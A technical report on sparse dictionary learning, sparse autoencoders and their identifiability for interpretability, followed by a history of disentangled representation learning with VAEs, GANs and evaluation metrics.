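The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients adds up to zero. Suppose two different codes with at most *k* non-zero entries reproduce the same vector. Their difference has at most 2*k* non-zero entries, and multiplying the dictionary by this difference gives zero, so the spark is at most 2*k*. A spark above 2*k* therefore guarantees that each vector has at most one code with *k* or fewer active atoms.

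No two of the three atoms lie on the same line, but all three add up to zero. Their spark is therefore 3, which guarantees uniqueness for one active atom but not for two.

Computing the spark is itself NP-hard. Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length one. A set of *s* atoms can be linearly dependent only if (*s* − 1)μ is at least 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. The classical condition for uniqueness follows:

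k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Each pair of the three atoms has an inner product of −½, so μ is ½ and *k* must be below 1.5. The guarantee therefore again covers only codes with one active atom. Under the same condition, orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimization with exact reconstruction both find the sparsest code.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, μ(*k* − 1) < 1, which can't guarantee uniqueness. Two active atoms satisfy it here, since ½ × 1 < 1, yet u₁ + u₂ has two codes. The classical condition is equivalent to μ(2*k* − 1) < 1, so a factor of 2 seems to be missing.

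Coherence gives very weak guarantees for dictionaries of the size used in interpretability. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.033. The condition therefore can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active atoms, and Nelson and colleagues use 40. Randomly chosen atoms typically have a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness for at most three active atoms.

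Coherence is so pessimistic because it depends on the single worst pair. In the 2000s, the theory of compressed sensing obtained much better guarantees by considering whole groups of atoms. The name comes from the original application, recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give its central bound. In this report's notation, with *d* dimensions, *m* atoms and *k* of them active, it is

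d ≥ C k log(m/k)

where *C* is a constant. For 40 active atoms out of 4,096, *k* log(*m*/*k*) is about 185. With sixteen times as many atoms it rises only to about 296. A layer of 768 neurons could therefore contain a very large number of features in recoverable form, provided that few are active at once and that *C* is not too large.

Most randomly generated dictionaries allow recovery when this bound holds, but a language model's feature directions are not random. The usual condition on the dictionary itself is the restricted isometry property. It requires that for every sufficiently sparse code a,

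(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for some small δ. The dictionary then nearly preserves the distances between sparse codes, so different codes give clearly different vectors even with some noise. The three atoms fail this for two active atoms. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) differ by (1, 1, 1), which the dictionary turns into zero.

### Learning the dictionary

When the dictionary is unknown, most classical algorithms alternate between finding the codes and updating the dictionary, as Olshausen and Field's did. These algorithms find the codes with matching pursuit or L1 minimization and differ mainly in how they update the dictionary.

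Engan, Aase and Husøy's method of optimal directions (MOD), from 1999, updates all the atoms at once. If the columns of X are the data vectors and the columns of A are their codes, the dictionary with the smallest squared error is

D = XAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

MOD uses this formula to directly compute the dictionary that minimizes the error for the current codes, then scales each atom back to length one. Olshausen and Field had instead taken a small step in a direction that reduced the error.

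K-SVD, by Aharon and colleagues, updates one atom at a time. It collects the data vectors that use the atom and subtracts the contributions of all other atoms from them. Singular value decomposition then finds the single direction that best explains what remains. This direction becomes the new atom, and the algorithm updates the atom's coefficients at the same time. Coefficients that were zero stay zero, so the update can't make the codes less sparse.

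Suppose the current dictionary has u₁ and u₃ right but places the second atom at 90 degrees instead of 120. The data vectors u₂ and 2u₂ still match this atom better than the other two, so if each code may have only one active atom, both vectors use it. The direction that best fits both is u₂, so K-SVD corrects the atom in one update. With one active atom per vector, the algorithm is a form of clustering in which each cluster is represented by a line instead of a point.

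MOD and K-SVD go through the whole data set before each round of updates. Mairal, Bach, Ponce and Sapiro's 2009 paper *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* removed this limitation. Their algorithm takes one data vector x (or a small batch), finds its code a by L1 minimization, and adds the result to two running totals:

P ← P + aaᵀ,  Q ← Q + xaᵀ

P records how strongly each pair of atoms has been active together, and Q records what the data looked like when each atom was active. These totals are all the algorithm needs to compute the best dictionary for the codes so far, so it can discard the data vector. It updates each atom in turn, starting from the previous dictionary, and then takes the next vector. Sparse autoencoders also train on a stream of data, but with ordinary gradient descent.

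None of these algorithms is sure to find the best dictionary. The problem is convex in the codes when the dictionary is fixed, and in the dictionary when the codes are fixed, but not in both together, so the result can depend on the starting point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a version with non-negative codes and an L1 penalty can be rewritten as a convex problem if the dictionary is large enough. For *N* data vectors, *N*(*N* + 1)/2 atoms suffice. With a thousand data vectors, that is 500,500 atoms, so the result is useful mainly for theory.

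### When is the dictionary itself unique?

Even the dictionary that best fits the data might not be the one that generated it. Two ambiguities are unavoidable, because reordering the atoms and their coefficients in the same way leaves the reconstructed data unchanged, and so does doubling an atom while halving its coefficients. Uniqueness therefore means that every other dictionary that fits the data differs only in the order, scale or sign of its atoms.

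Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that the spark condition from the previous problem also guarantees a unique dictionary, as long as the data are sufficiently varied. Suppose the true dictionary has a spark above 2*k*, the data contain no noise, and for every possible set of *k* atoms there are *k* + 1 data vectors that use exactly that set, with random coefficients. Then with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data with *k* or fewer active atoms per vector is the true one, up to order and scale. This holds whatever algorithm found the dictionary. An earlier uniqueness theorem had required the competing dictionary to satisfy the spark condition as well, and Hillar and Sommer removed that assumption.

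If only one of the three atoms is active at a time, three data vectors, one on each atom's line, are enough to learn the dictionary. With two active atoms, the data provide no information about the dictionary, because any two vectors on different lines can reproduce the whole plane. Requiring non-negative coefficients makes the code unique when the dictionary is known, but it doesn't make the dictionary unique. For example, atoms at 0, 100 and 230 degrees also reproduce every vector in the plane with at most two positive coefficients.

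The theorem requires 646,800 data vectors for a dictionary of 100 atoms with three active, and about 10⁹⁸ for one of 4,096 atoms with 40 active. Far fewer vectors may be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, so it can't certify any dictionary trained on a real language model. Real activations also contain noise, or at least parts that the dictionary does not reproduce.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment closer to the situation in interpretability. It randomly mixes the pixels of 16 by 16 patches of natural images into half as many numbers and learns a dictionary from the result. The atoms look like noise, but correlating each atom's coefficients with the original patches reveals the familiar oriented edges, so the mixing did not destroy the codes. An atom learned from a language model is also a list of numbers with no visible pattern, and researchers interpret it by looking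 at the texts on which it is active.

### Replacing the search with a trained encoder

All the methods so far solve a new optimization problem for every data vector, which takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of millions of activations. An alternative is to train a network to predict the code directly. This is called amortized inference because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses.

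Gregor and LeCun's 2010 paper *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* based such a network on ISTA. The ISTA update can take the form

a ← soft(Wx + Sa, θ)

where W = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD (I is the identity matrix) and θ = ηλ. Each repetition looks like a layer of a neural network. Gregor and LeCun fixed a small number of repetitions and trained W, S and θ so that the output came close to the codes that a full optimization had found. They called the result learned ISTA, or LISTA.

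The matrix S makes the update to each atom's coefficient depend on the other atoms' coefficients. In the three-atom example with a step size of 2/3, multiplying by S replaces each coefficient with the average of the three. With non-negative coefficients and no sparsity penalty, repeated updates for u₁ + u₂ give (0.33, 0.33, 0), then (0.56, 0.56, 0), then (0.70, 0.70, 0), approaching the true code (1, 1, 0).

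A standard sparse autoencoder leaves out S and the repetitions. Its encoder and decoder are

a = σ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Da + c

where σ sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) or keeps only the *k* largest values, b and c are constant vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. It also needs no codes to imitate. Gradient descent trains the encoder and dictionary together to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping the codes sparse.

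If the encoder measures how well each atom matches the input, so that W = Dᵀ and b = 0, a ReLU gives the right code for 2u₂, which is (0, 2, 0). For u₁ + u₂ it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right atoms at half the correct strength. Doubling W would correct this code but give (0, 4, 0) for 2u₂.

### Why one pass is not enough

No other choice of W solves the problem either. Let w₂ be the encoder's weights for the second atom. The encoder gives the right answer for u₂ alone and for u₁ + u₂ only if w₂ · u₂ = 1 and w₂ · (u₁ + u₂) = 1, so w₂ · u₁ must be 0. The same argument with u₂ + u₃ shows that w₂ · u₃ must also be 0. But u₂ = −(u₁ + u₃), so w₂ · u₂ would have to be 0, which contradicts w₂ · u₂ = 1. Adding a constant b can't help, because the output must be correct for both weak and strong inputs.

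O'Neill and colleagues prove that this holds whenever there are more atoms than dimensions and at least two atoms can be active at once. They consider the encoder's outputs before the ReLU on inputs with one active atom each. For the encoder to be correct on pairs of atoms, each of these outputs must respond to its own atom and be exactly zero for the others. That would require as many independent outputs as atoms, but the outputs are weighted sums of only *d* numbers. The amortization gap is the difference between the best codes such an encoder can produce and the best codes available.

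The theorem is a worst-case result. A one-pass encoder can't recover every sparse code exactly, but it could still be nearly right for most inputs. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results showing that an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary identifies the active atoms with high probability. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) finds that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

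O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data generated from 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between its codes and the true ones. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding with a full search scored more than 10% higher than the autoencoders.

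They also compared three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using dictionaries of 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. To score interpretability, they gave GPT-4o examples that strongly activated an atom and asked it to explain the atom. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The F1 score combines the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of activating examples it found.

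| Method | Reconstruction error | Average number of active atoms | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 0.061 | 36 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | About 0.6 |

The search produced the sparsest codes, if values below 0.00001 count as zero, but its reconstructions were worse and its atoms were no easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for data on this scale, so the result is weak evidence of what a good search could achieve. They also cannot explain why the encoder with a hidden layer scored so much higher. The synthetic experiments are therefore good evidence that the gap exists, but how much it matters for language models is still uncertain.

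There is also a reason to keep the encoder simple, since a powerful one might extract properties that the language model itself does not use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this concern too restrictive, because an activation is already the product of many rounds of complex computation. But how the model produced the activation doesn't settle what the later layers can read from it.

A compromise is to train an ordinary autoencoder, keep its dictionary, and then search for the codes. In the synthetic experiment with a known dictionary, this gave the most accurate codes of all the methods. With a learned dictionary, the search's codes were only about as accurate as the autoencoder's own, so searching did not make up for the worse dictionary.

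### What recent theory proves about sparse autoencoders

Dorrell summarizes two theorems showing that sparse autoencoders recover the true features if the data have a suitable structure. Cui and colleagues (2026) prove recovery when features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive inner product. The three atoms show why these conditions help. When only one is active, its inner products with the others are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero. Tang and colleagues (2025) show that only the true features minimize an approximation of the training loss, which is valid when features are sufficiently sparse.

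Wang and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity in the order of the atoms. They train an autoencoder to reconstruct its input from only the first few atoms of the dictionary and vary the number during training, so the most useful atoms should come first. They prove that it recovers the true atoms in order of frequency, along with their codes. The proof assumes noise-free data, a spark above 2*k*, non-negative codes, an encoder that can compute any function, and training that reaches the global minimum. The last two assumptions rule out the amortization gap and getting stuck in local minima.

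Their experiment shows how much these assumptions matter. With 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, five active at a time, a standard autoencoder's atoms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.479 with the true atoms (1 is a perfect match). The ordered version reached 0.814. Random atoms almost always satisfy the spark condition in this setting, so a low spark can't explain the standard version's failure. In a second synthetic test, however, the ordered version was about as consistent as the alternatives, so its advantage may depend on the data.

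Nelson and colleagues set a weaker standard than finding the true features. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same codes, up to order and sign. Any method that reliably finds the true features must pass this test, but a method could also pass by returning the same wrong features every time.

They first prove that encoders with the same dictionary can produce different codes. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs inputs equally well but activates different atoms on some of them. With the three atoms, for example, one encoder could code u₁ + u₂ as (1, 1, 0) and another as (0, 0, −1).

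Nelson and colleagues' positive result relaxes the restricted isometry property, which originally covers every possible set of active atoms, far too many to check. They require it only for sets made up of the atoms active on either of two actual inputs. If this relaxed property holds, if the reconstruction error is small on almost all inputs, and if the codes are varied enough, then two autoencoders must have nearly the same atoms and codes. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

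Being "varied enough" requires, among other things, that every atom have some chance of being the only one two random inputs share. This excludes hierarchies. If the feature "ASCII text in base64" (base64 is a way of writing data as letters and digits) appears only together with "base64", any two inputs that share the first also share the second. The low-error condition is also demanding. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best autoencoder tested had a squared error of 0.148 on inputs scaled to length one, so the theorem gives no reason to expect close agreement there.

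To test the theory, they generated data from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. They compared a standard encoder with two modified versions. The first allows negative coefficients, and the second also uses five LISTA-like steps and a training penalty that encourages the relaxed isometry property. The overlap in the table is the number of atoms active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one.

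| Encoder | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active atoms | Overlap when orthogonal matching pursuit finds the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, *k* largest values | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Negative coefficients, five steps and penalty | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The second row separates the two tasks. The runs had learned similar dictionaries, and a proper search found similar codes with them, but the one-pass encoders did not. Adding the penalty without the extra steps made almost no difference here, so the improvement in the last row came from the encoder. Training used about 82 million data vectors, so runs can agree with far fewer than Hillar and Sommer's 10⁹⁸. The standard encoder was at a disadvantage because the true coefficients were negative about half the time. On Pythia-160M, adding the extra steps reduced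 the reconstruction error but made the codes less repeatable, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process is the cause.

Dorrell makes no assumptions about how the data arose and asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, given non-negative codes and an L1 penalty. Each feature's coefficients are first shifted to have mean zero, then scaled so that the lowest is −1. If the atoms of two features are at an angle θ, then in an optimal dictionary −cos θ must lie within the range of the second feature's rescaled coefficients on inputs where the first feature is off.

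Hierarchies fail this condition. Whenever "base64" is off, "ASCII text in base64" is off too, with a rescaled value of −1. Then cos θ would have to be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a general feature alongside a special case that appears only with it. It may instead divide the general feature into cases such as letters and digits in base64, as Bricken and colleagues observed in their larger dictionaries. Dorrell concludes that this splitting is not evidence that language models lack hierarchies, because the method would produce it anyway.

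Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them may still be wrong. Trained autoencoders met the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on data less similar to it.

The same analysis shows that, with enough atoms, the optimal dictionary gives each direction in the data its own atom. In the three-atom example, the L1 penalty for u₁ + u₂ is 2 with its two true components and only 1 with a fourth atom at 60 degrees. A larger dictionary would therefore use a single atom for the combination, just as it could use "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle".

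## How were generative models trained to separate factors of variation?

A dictionary represents an image as a sum of atoms, but many causes of an image do not combine by addition. Moving a lamp changes pixels all over a picture, in ways that depend on every object in it. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012; journal version 2013) gave the example of shadows, which fall on other objects and create the illusion of edges. They doubted that a linear method such as ICA could recover the causes of such complex data, and looked to deep networks.

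In "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives" (2013), Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent aimed to disentangle the factors of variation in data. Learning invariant features, by contrast, discards whatever does not matter for one task. Because nobody knows in advance which factors later tasks will need, they recommended separating as many as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. They thought sparsity was one of ten general assumptions that could help, but they left open how to turn the aim into a training objective.

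Bengio made the aim easier to test in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) by proposing that a simple transformation of a disentangled representation, such as a weighted sum, should be able to predict each factor, ideally from only a few elements. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) added a stricter requirement that each latent should respond to one factor and be relatively insensitive to the others. The field never agreed on a single formal definition of disentanglement.

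None of these definitions requires a sparse code. Every photograph of a face has some pose, lighting and skin colour, so latents for these factors would be active for every image.

### Units that avoid prediction

Twenty years earlier, *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) had proposed an objective based on statistical independence. The goal was a factorial code, in which the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. Barlow and two colleagues had described this goal in 1989 but had no efficient general method for reaching it.

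In Schmidhuber's system, each unit has a predictor, a small network that sees all the other units and guesses this unit's output. If yᵢ is the output of unit *i* and Pᵢ is the guess, both sides work on the same quantity:

V = ½ Σ (Pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The sum runs over all units and all inputs. Training adjusts the predictors to reduce V and the units to increase it. A unit can keep V large only by varying in ways that cannot be predicted from the other units.

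One test used four input patterns with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. Two independent on/off units, each on a third of the time, produce these probabilities (both on, for example, has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). Seven of ten runs found such a code, and the other three lost information about the input. With sixteen patterns, each presented as one active input out of sixteen, only one run in ten fully succeeded. Schmidhuber described these as toy experiments and warned that training could get stuck in local optima. A later version, trained on photographs, learned edge detectors.

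The method also discourages local codes, in which exactly one unit is on for each input, because the state of any unit can always be predicted from the others. Training for independence can therefore produce different codes from training for sparsity, even though both ideas draw heavily on Barlow's work.

### InfoGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. This training does not require any particular random number to have a clear meaning.

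Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divided the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, and changed the objective to

min over G, max over D:  V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

Here V(D, G) is the standard objective for training a discriminator D against a generator G. The added term I is mutual information, which measures how much information an image contains about the code that produced it. InfoGAN estimates I with another network, Q, which predicts the code from the image. Q could do no better than chance if the code had no effect on the generator's output.

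For images of handwritten digits, Chen, Duan and colleagues used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. Training used no labels, but the ten-valued code came to determine which digit appeared, and the continuous codes controlled its slant and width. Once the researchers had matched each of the ten values to a digit, this code classified images with an error rate of 5%. On computer-generated faces, InfoGAN learned codes for horizontal pose, vertical pose and lighting. It also learned a code for the width of the face, which nobody had labelled.

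The extra term rewards codes that Q can recover, even if they are not meaningful. Scrambling the code values in a reversible way would leave the mutual information unchanged. The researchers also used their knowledge that there are ten digits when choosing the codes. Higgins and colleagues criticized this dependence on prior knowledge, as well as InfoGAN's unstable training and less varied images.

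### The variational autoencoder

Higgins and colleagues started from a different generative model, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE treats each data vector x as the result of two random steps. The first draws the latents z from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually an independent normal distribution for each latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second generates x from z.

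The encoder is a network that takes x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. It thus describes a range of plausible values instead of a single one. The model draws a value from this range as

z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise from the standard bell curve. Writing the draw this way lets gradient descent adjust μ and σ. The decoder, another network, takes z and returns a probability distribution over possible data vectors. Training maximizes

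E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original x, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the encoder's distribution q(z|x) differs from the prior p(z). For each latent it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information about x. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 specifies its value fairly precisely and adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes information. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't push the sampled values towards zero, because an unused latent is pure noise.

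### β-VAE and a stronger charge for information

Ordinary VAEs separated factors only on very simple data. Higgins and colleagues multiplied the charge by a constant β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 4, encoding one more nat of information in the latents improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 4 nats. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes this effect as restricting the capacity of the latents. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised, but did not prove, that this pressure would favour one latent per independent factor because the prior treats the latents as independent.

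An ordinary VAE trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, had a latent that changed the angle of the head together with emotion, glasses and gender. In a β-VAE with β = 250, separate latents controlled the angle, the emotion and the hair style. A β-VAE trained on images of chairs learned latents for width and leg style without labels.

The best β ranged from 5 for the chairs data set to 250 for CelebA. Researchers couldn't use the training objective to choose β, because a model that fits the data better may be less disentangled. They had to use some labelled examples or look at the images instead.

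Those images came from sweeps, the usual way to inspect such a model. The researcher encodes an image, changes one latent step by step while keeping the others fixed, and decodes each result. If the latent stands for one factor, only that factor changes across the row of images.

### dSprites

Faces have no complete list of true factors, so researchers also used dSprites, a set of artificial images that each show one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It can have any of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The set contains one image of each combination, for a total of 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels.

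*disentangled vae*, an independent replication published on GitHub, reports what changed when each of ten latents was swept from −3 to 3. It used a later version of β-VAE that sets a target for the KL term. The variance column gives σ², the encoder's uncertainty about the latent.

| Latents | What the sweep changed | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| z4 | Horizontal position | 0.0002 |
| z9 | Vertical position | 0.0004 |
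| z6 | Size, marked as uncertain | 0.0004 |
| z2 | Rotation | 0.0011 |
| z3 | Rotation, marked as uncertain | 0.0038 |
| z0, z1, z5, z7, z8 | No factor listed | 0.90 to 0.95 |

Five latents stayed close to the prior and were effectively unused, much as spare units in Schmidhuber's experiments often settled on a constant output. The model separated position cleanly, but it used two latents for rotation, perhaps because angles form a circle and a single latent varies along a line, and no latent represented shape alone.

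### Penalizing dependence between latents

The penalty in β-VAE removes useful information along with the dependence between latent variables. Two papers from 2018 tried to separate these effects. Kim and Mnih's *Disentangling by Factorising* introduced FactorVAE, and *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, introduced β-TCVAE.

Let q(z) be the distribution of latent values over the whole data set. Chen, Li and colleagues showed that the average KL term is the sum of three parts:

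I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part is the information the latents carry about the input. The middle part is the total correlation, which is zero when the latents are independent. For two on/off latents that are each on half the time and always have the same value, the total correlation is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The last part measures how far each latent, taken separately, departs from its prior.

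β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. The 2018 methods put extra weight only on the total correlation:

- FactorVAE subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective.
- β-TCVAE multiplies the total correlation by β and leaves the other two parts at their normal weight.

These objectives are equivalent when β = 1 + γ, but the total correlation is hard to compute because it depends on the whole data set. FactorVAE trains a discriminator to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones, in which each latent's value comes from a different image. If the latents are independent, shuffling doesn't change their distribution, so the discriminator does no better than chance. As in Schmidhuber's contest, one network detects dependence and another learns to remove it. β-TCVAE instead estimates the total correlation from each batch of training data. This estimate is biased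 but needs no extra network.

### How to measure disentanglement

Sweeps of a latent variable are easy to cherry-pick and hard to compare. Even so, Eastwood and Williams (2018) observed in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* that visual inspection was still the standard test of disentanglement.

Higgins and colleagues had proposed a numerical test of how well a model separates factors of variation. It uses pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the rest. The encoder processes both images in each pair, and the absolute difference in each latent is averaged over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages. If size has its own latent, that latent should differ least when size is the shared factor. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

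On dSprites, β-VAE scored about 99%, against 74% for InfoGAN and 62% for an ordinary VAE. But PCA scored 85%, although its components generally don't match the true factors, as Higgins and colleagues pointed out. The test therefore seems lenient. Chen, Li and colleagues objected that it does not check whether only one latent represents each factor.

"Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) instead. For each known factor, it takes the two latents that carry the most information about that factor and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger. Dividing this difference by the factor's entropy, the most information that any latent could carry about it, gives a score between 0 and 1. The MIG is the average of these scores over all factors.

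Eastwood and Williams use three scores. They train a predictor for each factor and record how much it relies on each latent.

- Disentanglement is high if each latent matters for only one factor. If p₁ to p_K are a latent's shares of importance for the K factors, its score is 1 + Σ pⱼ log_K pⱼ. This is 1 if one factor has the whole share and 0 if all shares are equal. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to important latents.
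- Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one latent. The formula is the same, applied to one factor's shares over all the latents, with their number as the base of the logarithm.
- Informativeness is the accuracy with which the latents predict the factors, which Eastwood and Williams report as a prediction error.

Suppose an object can be on the left or right (h = 0 or 1) and at the bottom or top (v = 0 or 1), with all four positions equally common. Three codes preserve this information perfectly but score differently:

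| Latents | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, v | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h + v, h − v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h, h, v | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |

In the second code, each latent carries half a bit about each factor, so both gaps are zero. A weighted sum still recovers h and v exactly, but it needs both latents equally. The third code has a duplicate. Each latent concerns only one factor, so disentanglement is perfect, but h has two equally informative latents and its gap is zero. (The completeness score assumes that the predictor relies on both copies equally.)

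All these measures require the true factors, so researchers can use them on dSprites but not on data whose factors are unknown. They also disagree. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) reports that, in one large comparison, five of six measures were correlated on dSprites but only mildly correlated on more realistic data.

### Scores and blurred images

Better separation usually came with worse reconstructions. A high β removes fine detail first, because describing it takes a lot of information and improves few pixels. VAEs train stably but often produce blurry samples even without a raised β, according to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022).

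FactorVAE improved the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih reported an average disentanglement score of about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Their score measures how often the latent that varies least across a group of images correctly identifies the factor those images share.

Chen, Li and colleagues also found that β-TCVAE fitted the data better than β-VAE at the same level of disentanglement. β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared on dSprites and on artificial faces. Across 40 random starts for each setting, lower total correlation was associated with a higher MIG. But even with the best settings, the worse half of the runs could score poorly, and only a researcher who already knew the factors could tell which runs had succeeded. Runs were also less likely to succeed when some combinations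 of factors were more common than others, as they are in most real data.

On the CelebA face dataset, β-TCVAE learned to represent 15 attributes, including baldness, face width and skin colour. Some latents encoded a different attribute at each end, such as a moustache and glasses or a smile and a shadow, and interpretability researchers would call these latents polysemantic.

### Why the approach did not extend to many concepts

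The models found a few smooth factors, without labels, in images of one centred face or one object. Several features of their design made it hard to go further.

The replication on dSprites had ten latents, half of them unused, while Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had thousands of atoms. The prior on each latent is also a bell curve. A latent for a rare concept, such as base64 text, would be zero for nearly all inputs, so it would fit this prior badly and the sharply peaked distributions in sparse coding much better.

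Natural scenes are also hard to represent with a fixed list of latents because the number of objects varies. "Horizontal position" is one factor in dSprites, but in a street scene each car and pedestrian has its own horizontal position. The latents must also encode which position belongs to which object, which is the binding problem again.

Finally, all these methods trained a new network to represent images. They did not explain the internal workings of a classifier or language model already trained for another purpose. A disentangled VAE could show that pose and lighting are separable, but not whether an existing face recognizer separates them.

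### Disentanglement research in 2025 and 2026

Research on disentanglement has continued. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) builds on the 2018 objective by splitting the total correlation into dependence between pairs of latents and dependence between larger groups. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the generative model with flow matching, which trains a network to transform noise gradually into data, and makes the transformation depend on the factors.

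According to a 2019 theorem, independent factors cannot be identified from unlabelled images without further assumptions, and many researchers now give the model more than such images. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) trains a VAE on actions paired with the resulting measurements, and links each action to the latents it affects. Its tests include the motion of a classical particle and small quantum systems. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) recovers physical constants, such as the stiffness of a spring, from simulated trajectories. In one of its simulations, two simpler methods learned latents that were correlated with the constants but did not fully separate them.

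*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) still uses no labels. It builds the representation by combining high-dimensional vectors that act as symbols, and derives an upper limit on how many distinct concepts such a representation can reliably hold. It tests the representation by swapping components between two images and checking that only one factor changes, a test similar to the sweeps of 2016.

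## Can factors of variation be recovered from unlabelled data alone?

Suppose two latents generate a collection of images. One, z₁, sets an object's horizontal position, and the other, z₂, sets its size. They are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, as the usual prior in a VAE assumes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new latents:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

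Changing u alone moves the object and enlarges it, so the new latents mix the two factors. But u and v are also independent standard Gaussians, because the probability density at (z₁, z₂) depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change.

A decoder can convert u and v back to z₁ and z₂ in its first step and then produce the same images. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* to show that a VAE can match the distribution of the images perfectly and still have the wrong latents. In their review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) describe the same ambiguity in factor analysis, a statistical method with Gaussian factors that is much older than VAEs.

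### Linear mixtures of sparse latents

The rotation is undetectable here only because the latents are Gaussian. Suppose instead that each latent is zero for 90% of the images and takes varying non-zero values for the rest. Both latents are then non-zero in 1% of the images, and at least one is non-zero in 19%. After the 45-degree rotation, u and v are both non-zero in that 19%. If they were independent, they would both be non-zero in only 3.6% of the images (0.19 × 0.19), so we can tell from their dependence that these are the wrong axes.

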